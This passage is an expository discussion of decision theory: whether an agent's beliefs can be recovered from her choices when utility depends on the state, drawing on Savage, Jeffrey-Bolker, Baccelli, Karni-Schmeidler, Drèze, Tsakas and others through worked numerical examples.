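| 100 yen to the dollar | 0.333 | 100 | 0.405 |
| 125 yen to the dollar | 0.333 | 125 | 0.324 |
| 150 yen to the dollar | 0.333 | 150 | 0.270 |

Both descriptions give the same ranking of acts. Under the description in yen, a dollar contributes 100 × 15/37 to an act's expected utility in the first state, 125 × 12/37 in the second, and 150 × 10/37 in the third. All three products equal 1,500/37, so dollars won in different states still count equally.

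Each description also satisfies Savage's uniqueness result. The only probabilities that fit are the equal ones if getting a dollar whatever happens counts as a constant act, and the unequal ones if getting 100 yen whatever happens does. But these are different acts, because 100 yen is worth a dollar in one state and 67 cents in another. So we can use the result to find the agent's probabilities only after we have decided which prizes are worth the same to her in every state.

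If we knew that she buys everything in Tokyo, at prices that don't depend on the exchange rate, the description in yen would be more plausible. But her ranking of acts is the same wherever she shops, so we would have learned this about her desires from something other than that ranking.

### What the observer does learn

Eva's ranking fixes how much each prize in each state contributes to her choices, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Ten dollars if she lives counts ten times as much as ten dollars if she dies. But the ranking doesn't determine how much of that factor of ten comes from belief and how much from desire, so it leaves her probabilities open.

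Baccelli notices that this affects beliefs more than desires. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same number, so if the utility gap between $10 and $20 is twice the gap between $20 and $25 when Eva lives, it remains so under every rescaling. Economists can therefore learn from someone's bets how cautious she is with money in a given state, but not how likely she thinks that state is.

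How much this matters depends on why we are observing Eva. If we only want to predict which bets she will accept, 1/11 works as well as 1/2. The choice between them would matter if Eva were a doctor who knew her own condition well and her family wanted her opinion. In Baccelli's version of the Mr. Smith story, Mr. Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have the operation.

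Wrong probabilities can also eventually lead to wrong predictions. If Eva learns that some of the states are not the true one, the observer can rule out the same states, and the two descriptions will still agree. But Karni points to insurance, where clients can influence their own risks. An insurer whose wrong probabilities still fit a client's present choices may mispredict her preferences after new information arrives. He may then offer her a policy that she is willing to buy but that doesn't give her the incentives he intended.

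Choices constrain probability and utility even less if probabilities can depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose a manager would work harder on a project after betting on its success. Her effort raises its probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8, but leaves her so tired that a prize otherwise worth 100 is worth only 62.5 to her. The bet has an expected utility of 50 with or without the extra effort, so her willingness to bet doesn't show whether she expects to influence the result. Baccelli shows that whole rankings of acts can satisfy Savage's axioms while probabilities and utilities both vary with the act in ways that cancel out.

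Eva may still have definite beliefs, but her choices between acts are not enough evidence to recover them. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* suggests adding hypothetical preferences, such as what she would choose if she thought death less likely.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids the assumption about constant acts because Ann ranks propositions instead of acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a reason to prefer this approach. Savage treated a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome, but a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Broome doubts that any outcome has a value that doesn't depend on further beliefs, except perhaps a complete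 description of the world.

Let P(A) be the probability of a proposition A and U(A) its desirability. For any A and B that can't both be true, the weighted average that gave Dora's plain ice cream its value is:

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An observer can use this to compare probabilities. Suppose Ann would be equally pleased to get an ice cream from the van or from her neighbour, each with desirability 1, and that a letter from the bank has desirability 0. At most one of the three will happen. If the van has probability 0.3 and the neighbour and the letter 0.2 each, "the van or the letter" has desirability 0.6 and "the neighbour or the letter" has desirability 0.5. Ann prefers the first because the van is more likely than the neighbour. If they were equally likely, she would be indifferent. One of Bolker's axioms requires this test for equal probability to give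 the same answer whatever replaces the letter, as long as Ann doesn't like the replacement exactly as much as the ice cream.

The test works only for propositions that Ann likes equally. When she likes one more than another, probability and desirability can be traded against each other. Bolker proved that if P and U represent her preferences, then so do

P′(A) = P(A) × [c × U(A) + d]

U′(A) = [a × U(A) + b] / [c × U(A) + d]

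for any fixed numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. The number ad − bc must be positive, so that the new desirabilities keep the old order. The factor c × U(A) + d must be positive for every proposition Ann ranks. And it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that certainty keeps a probability of 1. No other pairs represent her preferences.

It is convenient to give the certain proposition a desirability of 0 both before and after the change. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and the new probability is P(A) × [1 + c × U(A)]. Suppose A is the proposition that the van comes today, with a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 1. Its negation must then have a desirability of −1, so that the two average 0. If a = 1 and c = 1/2, we get:

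| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van comes | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| The van doesn't come | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

The new desirabilities still average 0, since 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/4 × 2 = 0. Ann still prefers the van to come, and all her other preferences between propositions stay the same, provided she ranks nothing as low as −2 on the original scale. So an observer who knows all her preferences can't tell whether she thinks the van has an even chance of coming or will probably come.

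He can't even be sure which of two propositions she thinks more likely. If the van had a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1, the same transformation would raise its probability to 0.6. A coin landing heads, which she has no feelings about and thinks has a probability of 0.5, would stay at 0.5, so the van would go from less likely than heads to more likely.

Still, this leaves an observer much less freedom than Savage's theory does if utilities may vary with the state, since he can then choose a separate factor for each state. In Jeffrey's theory, once he has set the desirability of the certain proposition to 0, only the number c affects the probabilities. Any two propositions that Ann likes equally have the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same whatever c is, and any proposition as good as the certain one keeps its probability. The difference arises because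 Jeffrey's agent also ranks the states themselves as news. Eva's bets didn't reveal how much she minds dying, but in Jeffrey's theory she would rank "I die this year" directly against "I live".

The comparison with Savage's theory looks less favourable if we grant Savage his assumption, because he then gets exactly one probability function. Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey explain this by saying that Savage uses more preferences, including preferences about acts the agent thinks impossible, such as one on which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

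### Reading the transformation

We can picture the transformation by drawing an arrow for each proposition. The arrow for A ends P(A) units to the right of its start and P(A) × U(A) units up, or down if U(A) is negative, so its slope is U(A), the desirability of A. We combine two propositions that can't both be true by putting their arrows end to end. Ann prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes.

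When the van has an even chance of coming, the arrow for its coming goes 1/2 to the right and 1/2 up, and the arrow for its not coming goes 1/2 to the right and 1/2 down. The transformation above moves each tip sideways by half its distance from the horizontal axis, to the right if the tip is above the axis and to the left if it is below. The first arrow now goes 3/4 to the right and the second goes 1/4. The arrows keep their order of steepness as long as none of them reaches the vertical axis.

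This also shows that the probabilities are unique if there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be. Some arrows then point almost straight up and others almost straight down. Any sideways shift would push an arrow past the vertical axis and give some proposition a negative probability, so c must be 0.

In the picture, probability and desirability look like two coordinates of a single thing, and one might conclude that the division between them is arbitrary. On that view, P is one of two measures that together describe what Ann prefers, and nothing makes it a measure of belief. An agent's choice of starting probabilities would then be part of her values, and there would be no fact about whether Ann gives the van probability 1/2 or 3/4.

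An umbrella example makes this harder to accept. Suppose Ann thinks that rain has a probability of 1/2 whether or not she takes her umbrella, and that she is as likely to take it as to leave it. We again apply the transformation with c = 1/2.

| | Desirability before | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and rain | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.300 |
| Umbrella and dry weather | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
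| No umbrella and rain | −1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| No umbrella and dry weather | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

Taking the umbrella is better on both descriptions. But according to the new probabilities, the chance of rain is 57% if Ann takes it and 26% if she doesn't, so leaving it at home would be a sign of good weather. Ann would deny this, and it would be strange to say that she was only reporting her values. We can't tell from her preferences between propositions which description is right, but she may have beliefs that those preferences don't determine.

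*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent paper, compares Savage's theory with Jeffrey and Bolker's and favours the second, partly because it allows the agent to have probabilities for her own acts, while Savage's does not. One reply in the attached discussion describes the lack of unique probabilities in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory as a built-in form of imprecision, which we could remove by assuming unbounded utility or by adding the agent's own judgements of which propositions are more probable.

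"Imprecision" describes the observer's knowledge well, but it could mislead us about Ann. She may be quite sure that the van has an even chance, in which case a range of probabilities fits her preferences only because the observer can learn so little from them. Another participant in the discussion questions whether we need to start from preferences at all. We could assume that Ann has probabilities and desirabilities and make Jeffrey's averaging formula an axiom about them. That would be enough for a theory of how belief and desire are related, but an observer would have to find out Ann's probabilities some other way.

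### Zeros stay where they are

The transformations can change a probability of 1/2 to 1/11 or 3/4, but not to zero, and they cannot change zero to anything else. In the version for acts, the new probability of a state is p(s) × k(s) / K. Since k(s) and K are positive, the new probability is zero exactly when p(s) is zero. An event gets a new probability of zero only if all its states do, so the same holds for events. With infinitely many states, it still holds if the factors k(s) have an upper limit and never fall below some fixed positive number.

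If Eva gave dying a probability of zero, the observer could multiply it by a tenth or by a million and still get zero. If she gives it any positive probability and cares at all which prize her heirs receive, the observer can tell from her bets that the probability is not zero, but not what it is.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory gives the same result, because the new probability is the old one multiplied by c × U(A) + d, which must be positive. But none of the propositions that Ann ranks has a probability of zero to begin with. The theory requires that if she prefers A to B, and the two can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If B had a probability of zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as A. Broome reports that Bolker leaves propositions with a probability of zero out of the ranking, and no transformation can bring them back.

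In Savage's theory, the acts Ann ranks still specify outcomes for events with probability zero, and an observer identifies these events by her indifference to what any act yields in them. Rescaling by positive factors cannot turn a zero probability into a positive one, but as Baccelli points out, Ann would be just as indifferent if she thought the event possible and valued all outcomes equally in it.

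## Finding evidence that separates belief from desire

Eva thinks she has an even chance of dying this year, but the observer infers from her bets that she puts the chance at 1/11. More bets of the same kind can't correct his error, so he needs another kind of evidence.

### Asking her, and paying for accuracy

He could ask Eva. If she is honest and knows what she believes, she will say "one half". Economists have usually wanted more, partly because they want to know which beliefs someone is ready to act on. One common remedy is to pay people for accurate answers.

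Under a quadratic scoring rule, Eva reports a probability r of dying. She receives 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if she lives, and her heirs receive 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if she dies. Someone who values each dollar equally in both cases does best by reporting her real probability. But a dollar is worth only 0.1 to Eva if she dies, so the expected utility of her report is

50 × (1 − r²) + 5 × (1 − (1 − r)²)

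which is highest at r = 1/11. The payment leads her to report exactly the number that the observer had wrongly inferred.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering. Money is worth far more to her if he recovers, so under the same rule she would report 90%. If a leading specialist also put the husband's chances at 10%, a researcher might conclude that she was deceiving herself, even though she and the specialist agree.

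### Mr. Smith's four reactions

Baccelli uses the example of Mr. Smith, whose wife is having an operation, to distinguish four ways the value of money can depend on the state of the world. In all four, $x is worth x to him if she lives.

| If his wife dies, Mr. Smith would be | Worth of $x to him then | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | 1/2 | different answers for different prizes |
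| ascetic | −x | 1/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | a probability of 0 |
| downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | a probability of 1/3 |

Only the cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's axioms; the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of them. Eva's case is like the downhearted husband's, with a tenth in place of a half.

### Imaginary lotteries

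The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about lotteries whose prizes are complete situations, such as "Eva lives and has an extra $1" or "Eva dies and her heirs have an extra $10". Each lottery sets the chance of each situation, so Eva can set aside her own opinion of her health.

Suppose the observer asks her to imagine an even chance of dying, and she is indifferent between $1 if she lives and $10 if she dies. The two prizes must then be worth the same to her, since the stated chances are equal. Suppose she is also indifferent between these prizes in real bets, which depend on her own probabilities. She must then think she is as likely to die as to live. If she had instead been indifferent between $1 if she lives and $1 if she dies in the imaginary lottery, the same real bets would have implied that her probability of dying was 1/11.

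If the stated chance of dying were always one half, Eva could replace it with her own figure without her answers revealing this. The method therefore also asks her to compare lotteries with different chances of death, and Baccelli's main criticism concerns these comparisons. At the extreme, Eva has to say whether she prefers a situation in which she certainly lives to one in which she certainly dies. She can have a preference, but if she has no influence over her survival, no choice could express it. Karni and Schmeidler avoid the impossible options that Savage uses, but they still ask Eva for choices she could not make.

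The method also assumes that Eva values money in each state the same way when she imagines that state as when she makes real bets. This assumption could fail for someone who misjudges how she would feel about leaving money to her heirs. And the method can't fully identify the devastated husband's beliefs. His answers would show that no prize matters to him if his wife dies, which explains his lack of interest in betting on her death, but they wouldn't show how likely he thinks her death is.

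### The archer who can miss on purpose

If Eva could influence her survival, some of those choices would become real. In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze developed a method for such cases that uses choices by people who can influence the event they are betting on. Observers usually try to exclude such choices.

Suppose an archer has a 3/4 chance of hitting a target if he tries and a 1/4 chance if he aims to miss. He is a bad loser, so a dollar is worth half as much to him after a miss. If he will get $a for a hit and $b for a miss, his expected utilities are:

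- trying to hit: 3/4 × a + 1/4 × b/2
- aiming to miss: 1/4 × a + 3/4 × b/2

He tries as long as b is less than twice a. When b is exactly twice a, he doesn't care whether he hits, so $2 after a miss must be worth the same to him as $1 after a hit.

The observer can find this point without watching the archer shoot, because the rate at which he would trade one prize for the other jumps there, where b is twice a. While he is trying to hit, he would give up $1 of the prize for a hit in return for $6 more for a miss. Once he is aiming to miss, he would give up the same $1 for 67 cents more for a miss.

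An observer who wrongly assumed that a dollar was worth the same after a miss as after a hit would infer from the first exchange rate that the probabilities were 6/7 for a hit and 1/7 for a miss. These are the true probabilities multiplied by 8/7 for a hit and 4/7 for a miss. Applying the same factors to the archer's chances when he aims to miss gives 2/7 for a hit and 3/7 for a miss, which add up to only 5/7. Many rescalings of a single set of probabilities add up to 1, but with these two sets, only the true probabilities add up to 1 in both.

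Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, states this as a theorem. It requires at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities (none is a weighted combination of the others) as there are states. It also assumes that every way of influencing the result is equally burdensome to the agent, and that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. The manager who tired herself out to make her project succeed would violate the first of these assumptions.

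Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives counterexamples to this theorem and to Drèze's. In the example against Drèze, the agent could bring about several sets of probabilities, but one state is so much better than the other that she always chooses the same set. An archer who hated missing so much that he always tried to hit the target, whatever the bet, would be like this. The observer would see only one exchange rate and would learn nothing from the archer's ability to miss on purpose. The method therefore works only if the different probabilities affect the agent's choices. It can't help with Mr. Smith, because he has no influence over the operation.

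### People who are unsure of the probabilities

A spectator with no influence over the shot can show the same kind of jump. Suppose that, like the archer, she values a dollar half as much after a miss as after a hit. She thinks the chance of a hit is between 1/4 and 3/4, and she judges every bet by the chance in that range that makes it look worst. She therefore values a bet at the lower of the archer's two sums, whereas he valued it at the higher. A bet that pays $1 for a hit and $2 for a miss is worth 1 to her whatever the chance of a hit, so she can use it to protect herself against her uncertainty. The observer can find out which bets she uses this way, and so learn which prizes are worth the same to her.

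Mononen proves a general result of this kind for dual-self expected utility, which describes a person as if she had two selves. One self chooses a set of probabilities to make an act look as good as possible, and the other chooses probabilities from that set to make it look as bad as possible. The main condition is full-dimensional uncertainty, which requires, among other things, that she be unsure of the relative chances of any two states that affect her preferences. Her choices then determine the overall range of probabilities she uses and her utilities, apart from their zero and unit. In a more general version, which adds a separate adjustment for each set of probabilities, her choices determine the range and the differences between utilities within each state, but not how utility levels compare across states.

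The condition can also be stated in terms of preferences. If an agent is indifferent between two acts, and remains so whenever a lottery combines each with the same third act, then the two acts must be equally good in every state. Eva violates this condition because she is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if she lives and one that pays $10 if she dies, and would remain so in any such lottery, even though the first bet is better if she lives and the second is better if she dies.

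Anyone who satisfies independence violates the result's condition in the same way, so the result does not apply to agents who maximize expected utility. The observer can use choices to separate belief from desire in some people who depart from the theory, but not in those who follow it. Baccelli warns that even when the method works, the resulting range may not measure belief alone. A wide range could mean that the spectator knows little about archery, or that she is very cautious when she doesn't know the odds.

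### Betting on something else

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) offers a method for identifying the beliefs of agents who maximize expected utility and can't influence the event they care about. The agent bets on a proxy instead of the event itself. A proxy is a related fact that she wouldn't care about if she already knew how the event had turned out.

He again uses the example of the woman with the paralysed husband. She would pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both states, this would again suggest that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery.

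Now suppose her husband enters a trial of a new drug. She knows he has an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, but not which one he gets. The observer offers her bets on which he received, first bets that count only if he recovers, and then bets that count only if he stays paralysed.

1. If he recovers, she is indifferent between winning $1 if he had the drug and $4 if he had the placebo. All these winnings come in a world where he has recovered, so a dollar is worth the same to her in both bets. She therefore thinks that, given his recovery, there is an 80% chance that he had the drug.
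2. If he stays paralysed, she is indifferent between winning $3 if he had the drug and $2 if he had the placebo. The corresponding chance is 40%.
3. Let x be her overall probability that he recovers. Her overall probability that he had the drug must be 50%, so 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, and x = 0.25.
4. The observer can now work out her probability for each combination.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
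|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

5. The placebo has no effect, so her probability that he recovers given the placebo is what she believed before the trial. It is 0.05/0.50, or 10%.

We can now use the insurance policy to work out how much more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers than if he doesn't. If she buys the policy, she has a 0.1 chance that he recovers and she loses the $10,000 premium, and a 0.9 chance that he doesn't and she ends up $90,000 ahead. She is indifferent between buying and not buying only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers.

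The proxy doesn't have to influence the event. Tsakas also suggests using a favourable diagnosis that may come from an expert or a charlatan, or a gene that half of all men carry and that is known to correlate with recovery. If the observer had used the gene and obtained the same 80% and 40%, her belief would be 25%, because she held her overall belief before anyone mentioned the gene.

The method makes several assumptions:

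- Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had. If she feared long-term side effects, winning money after he took the drug might be worth less to her.
- She must accept that he had an even chance of getting the drug.
- She must think that the placebo made no difference.
- She must think that the drug does make a difference. Otherwise her two conditional probabilities would both be 50%, and the equation for x would have infinitely many solutions.

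If we grant the first assumption, her choices can test the last. Tsakas concedes that choices can't verify the other assumptions, though they may sometimes refute them. He compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another variable chosen for the purpose. It is easier to believe that the woman is indifferent to which pill her husband took than that his recovery doesn't affect what money is worth to her.

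The estimate can be sensitive to small errors. If she had given 45% instead of 40% in the second step, the result would have been about 6% instead of 10%. This sensitivity increases as the two conditional probabilities get closer, so the observer should choose a proxy that she thinks is strongly related to recovery.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a similar idea in 1926, basing his measurements on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent. Some later writers tried to find a neutral event with a probability of one half by checking that the agent doesn't mind which of two prizes she gets if the event happens and which she gets if it doesn't. But someone could pass this test while giving the event a probability of 1/3, if prizes were worth twice as much to her when it happened. Tsakas requires only that the agent be indifferent to the proxy once she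 knows the result she cares about.

### Do we need more than choices?

Baccelli claims that if an agent has no influence over an event, any complete method for identifying her beliefs about it must use preferences that go beyond choice. He gives separate arguments for the two pairs of husbands.

The choices of the devastated and downhearted husbands fit more than one description. Assuming that money is worth the same in both states doesn't avoid the problem. Saying that Mr. Smith regards "$50 and she lives" as no better than "$50 and she dies" attributes to him an attitude that no choice of his could express.

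For the cautious and ascetic husbands, Baccelli considers an agent for whom $x is worth x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. He knows of no theorem that could be used to recover her probabilities from her choices, because her preferences in different events have too little in common, and he conjectures that none exists. This argument is weaker, since someone might still find such a theorem.

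Tsakas's method doesn't refute Baccelli's original claim. The woman makes only ordinary choices, but the observer has to assume that she doesn't care which treatment her husband had, and her choices can't establish that. Mononen's result is an exception to the claim, because it uses only choices between acts and doesn't require the agent to have any influence. Baccelli himself argued in 2019 that departures from expected utility could make beliefs identifiable. His original claim should therefore be limited to agents who maximize expected utility.

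### Fans who refuse free money

Some people seem to care about the event they are betting on, not just the prize. Brandenburger, Ghirardato and colleagues (2024), in *Event Valence and Subjective Probability*, discuss experiments in which sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid them $20 if their own team lost. They usually accepted the same bet on another team.

Refusing the bet violates monotonicity, the axiom that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Brandenburger and his co-authors replace it with the weaker axiom that two acts are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. With the other standard axioms, this yields an expected-utility representation in which the states' probabilities must add up to 1, but some can be below 0 or above 1. They call these signed probabilities.

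They interpret an agent's willingness to bet on an event as the sum of an ordinary probability and a valence, which measures how much the event attracts or repels her. Suppose a fan thinks her team has a 40% chance of losing, and losing has a valence of −0.5. Her willingness to bet on a loss is −0.1, so she refuses even a free bet on it. A win then has a valence of 0.5 and a probability of 60%, so her willingness to bet on a win is 1.1.

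Someone could exploit her by selling her a ticket for $1.05 that pays $1 if her team wins. Brandenburger and colleagues reply that she may not want to repeat the purchase, and that she gains something other than money by backing her team. If she enjoys backing it, the reply is good, but then her outcomes include more than the money the observer listed.

The fan's preferences determine the signed probability of −0.1, but not how to divide it between belief and valence. A 30% chance of losing with a valence of −0.4 would fit them equally well. The theory chooses the division that makes valence as small as possible overall while preserving the ratios between the positive signed probabilities. This assigns a loss a probability of 0 and a valence of −0.1, so a woman who thinks her team has a 40% chance of losing appears certain that it will win. Anyone who refused every bet on a state would likewise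 appear certain that it won't occur. This choice therefore gives the simplest description of the fan's departure from the ordinary theory, but it is not a reliable guide to her beliefs.

The theory also predicts that a fan who refuses a $20 bet on her team's loss will refuse such a bet at any stake. In one of the experiments, fans became more willing to accept as the prize grew, a result the paper describes as unexplained.

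### Is there a belief to find?

All these methods assume that Eva has a definite belief that her bets don't reveal. Someone who thinks a person's beliefs are just whatever best describes her choices would disagree. On that view, 1/2 and 1/11 describe Eva equally well, and we may use whichever is more convenient. If her beliefs also depend on her hypothetical preferences, Karni and Schmeidler's questions can settle which number is right. If beliefs are separate mental states that help cause preferences, even a unique representation of all her preferences could be wrong about her beliefs.

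Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) argues that representation theorems can't show by themselves that an agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Suppose we describe Ann as assigning probability 0.3 to rain and 0.1 to snow, and she thinks they can't both happen. We could instead measure her beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Rain then gets 3.7, snow gets 1.9 and "rain or snow" gets 4.6, although the first two numbers add up to 5.6. On this description, Ann's beliefs violate the addition law, and she doesn't maximize expected utility either. Instead, she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief, multiplies by the utilities and adds up the results. Her choices are the same on both descriptions.

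Zynda has arguably only changed the units, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both descriptions give the same ranking of events by how likely Ann thinks they are, and the same comparisons between gaps in her degrees of belief. Still, his example shows that we can't use a theorem about preferences to determine which scale her mind uses, if it uses one at all. Eva's case is a greater problem for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from choices. On one description, she thinks dying is as likely as living, and on the other, she thinks it ten times less likely. The two descriptions imply different degrees of surprise if she survives the year, so they differ by more than a change of units.

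Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), criticize two uses of representation theorems. One is to define degrees of belief and utilities as whatever functions the theorem supplies. People often violate the axioms, as the Allais choices show, so by this definition they would have no degrees of belief or utilities. The other use is to justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that even if rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that people should maximize expected utility as calculated from their actual beliefs and desires.

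We can illustrate this with Fay, who bets exactly as Eva does. Like Eva, she thinks she has an even chance of dying, but she values a dollar for her heirs as much as a dollar for herself. She refuses to pay $2 for a life insurance policy that pays $11, although by her own beliefs and values its expected value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 9 = 3.5. Fay seems to be making a mistake. But her ranking of acts is the same as Eva's and satisfies all the axioms, so we cannot use the theorem to criticize her. If we define her beliefs by the state-independent representation, we have to say that she gives death a probability of 1/11 and that her choice was correct.

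Someone who defines beliefs by preferences can reply that Fay couldn't believe one thing and consistently bet as if she believed another. This is plausible if betting is the only way she could show her belief. It is much less plausible if she also tells her family that her chances are even, makes a will, and refuses to plan anything for next year. A defender of the definition could count these choices too, but would then have to give up the idea that a ranking of monetary bets is enough to define her beliefs.

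Edward Elliott tries to answer the objection that ordinary people violate the axioms in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017). His theorem covers people whose degrees of belief may be incoherent and who maximize expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. If someone evaluates those gambles in the required way, we can measure her beliefs even if she makes many mistakes elsewhere. This removes much of the reason to say that she has no beliefs. The theorem doesn't help with Fay, who satisfies even the stricter axioms.

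In another article from 2017, *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott argues that theorems like Savage's leave out some of people's beliefs. While Ann is deciding whether to cross the road, she may think she probably will. Savage's theorem gives no probability to an agent's own acts, so if Ann's beliefs were just the probabilities it supplies, she couldn't have this belief. Jeffrey's theory allows it, but Elliott doubts that Jeffrey's theory is much better suited to defining belief.

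Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) reverses the usual order by starting with probabilities and utilities and deriving preferences from them. Under his basic principle, dominance, one act is better than another if it is better in every state. He adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between acts. For example, if two states are equally probable, moving some utility from one to the other should make no difference to her. For Fay, the insurance policy is worth −2 if she lives and 9 if she dies. Moving 5.5 units from the second state to the first gives 3.5 in both. This is better than the 0 she gets in both without the policy, so she should buy it.

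Unlike the representation theorem, this explains Fay's mistake. But it relies on the principle about moving utility for much of what the usual theory got from independence. A cautious person might refuse to accept a loss in one state for an equal gain in another, and Easwaran needs a reason to call her irrational. He also has to assume that Fay's probabilities and utilities have definite values before she forms any preferences between acts, so an observer still has to find out those values to tell her apart from Eva.

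## Interpreting a probability of zero

If Eva didn't care what her heirs received, the observer would have to conclude from her bets that she was certain to survive the year, because Savage's theory assigns a probability of zero to any event in which she is indifferent between all outcomes.

### What makes an event null

Savage starts by defining what it is to prefer one act to another given an event. Suppose we want to know whether Ann prefers act f to act g given rain. We keep what each act yields when it rains, change both so that they yield the same thing when it doesn't, and ask which of the modified acts she prefers. The sure-thing principle ensures that her answer doesn't depend on which shared outcome we choose.

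An event B is null for an agent if she is indifferent between any two acts given B. Changing what an act yields in B, even to death, would not change how much she likes the act.

Savage calls a null event "virtually impossible", and null events behave much like impossible ones. Any part of a null event is null, and so is the union of finitely many null events. If dry weather is null for Ann, her preferences given rain are the same as her preferences overall.

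We can see why a null event has probability zero by comparing two acts available to an agent who prefers ice cream to death. One yields ice cream if B happens and death if it doesn't. The other yields death regardless, so it is a bet on an impossible event. The acts differ only when B happens, so if B is null, she is indifferent between them, and B counts as no more likely than an impossible event. Conversely, if B weren't null, she would have to prefer ice cream to death given B, as she does in general, so she would prefer the bet on B.

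This argument works whatever the reason for her indifference. She might be certain that B won't happen, in which case Baccelli calls B "cognitively null". Or she might not care what she gets if B happens, even if she thinks it could. Baccelli then calls B "conatively null", where "conative" means having to do with desire. An event can be null in both ways.

Savage recognized the second possibility in one special case. If every event is null, the agent is indifferent between all acts. She can't sensibly think everything virtually impossible, since something has to happen, so Savage says that such a person "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He found the case uninteresting and ruled it out by requiring everyone to prefer some outcome to another. But someone can meet that requirement and still not care what she gets in one particular event, and Savage calls that event virtually impossible.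 Baccelli sees no difference in principle between the two cases. If we can't infer anything about someone's beliefs from total indifference, we can't infer how likely she thinks an event is from her indifference to what she gets in it.

### Three people who take the same gamble

A dealer is about to toss a coin. He offers a gamble that yields ice cream if the coin lands heads and death if it lands tails. Cal, Dee and Eve each choose the gamble over getting nothing.

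- Cal has Ann's utilities, which are 1 for ice cream, 0.99999 for nothing and 0 for death. She gives tails a probability of 0.
- Dee gives tails a probability of 1/2. Her utilities are 1 for death, 0.4 for nothing and 0 for ice cream.
- Eve, who is not the Eva with the heirs, also gives tails a probability of 1/2. She has Ann's utilities if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, she is indifferent among ice cream, nothing and death.

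We can set Eve's utility for everything after tails at 0, because any other fixed number would change all her expected utilities by the same amount.

| Act | Cal's expected utility | Dee's | Eve's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream if heads, death if tails | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.99999 | 0.4 | 0.499995 |
| Ice cream regardless | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Death regardless | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Death if heads, ice cream if tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

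Cal takes the gamble because she expects ice cream. Dee takes it because it gives her an even chance of death. Eve takes it because she thinks only about heads, where ice cream is slightly better than nothing. Ann would refuse it if she thought the coin was fair, since it would be worth only 0.5 to her. Bob would too, because getting nothing is almost as good to him as death.

### Finding Dee

The simplest test is to offer each of them a choice between certain death and certain ice cream. Dee chooses death, and the other two choose ice cream.

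Swapping heads and tails also works. The new gamble yields death on heads and ice cream on tails. Dee thinks the two sides are equally likely, so she takes this gamble as readily as the first. Cal now expects to die and refuses. Eve also refuses, because she cares only about what happens on heads, which is now death.

What can the observer conclude when someone takes both gambles? Let I, N and D be her utilities for ice cream, nothing and death, and let t be her probability for tails. If each outcome is worth the same to her however the coin lands, her two choices tell him that

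(1 − t) × I + t × D > N

(1 − t) × D + t × I > N

Adding these gives I + D > 2N, which doesn't contain t. So he knows that she would prefer an even chance of ice cream or death to getting nothing, whatever she believes about this coin.

He doesn't yet know that Dee prefers death to ice cream. Someone who found life without ice cream barely worth living, with utilities of 1 for ice cream, 0.4 for nothing and 0 for death, would also take both gambles. To distinguish Dee from such a person, he can go back to offering a choice between certain death and certain ice cream.

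Nobody is likely to make that offer seriously, so in practice the observer has to ask what she would choose. Savage thought this method was halfway between watching someone's behaviour and asking how she feels. He considered it a compromise for predicting what people do, but the right method for checking whether our own decisions are consistent.

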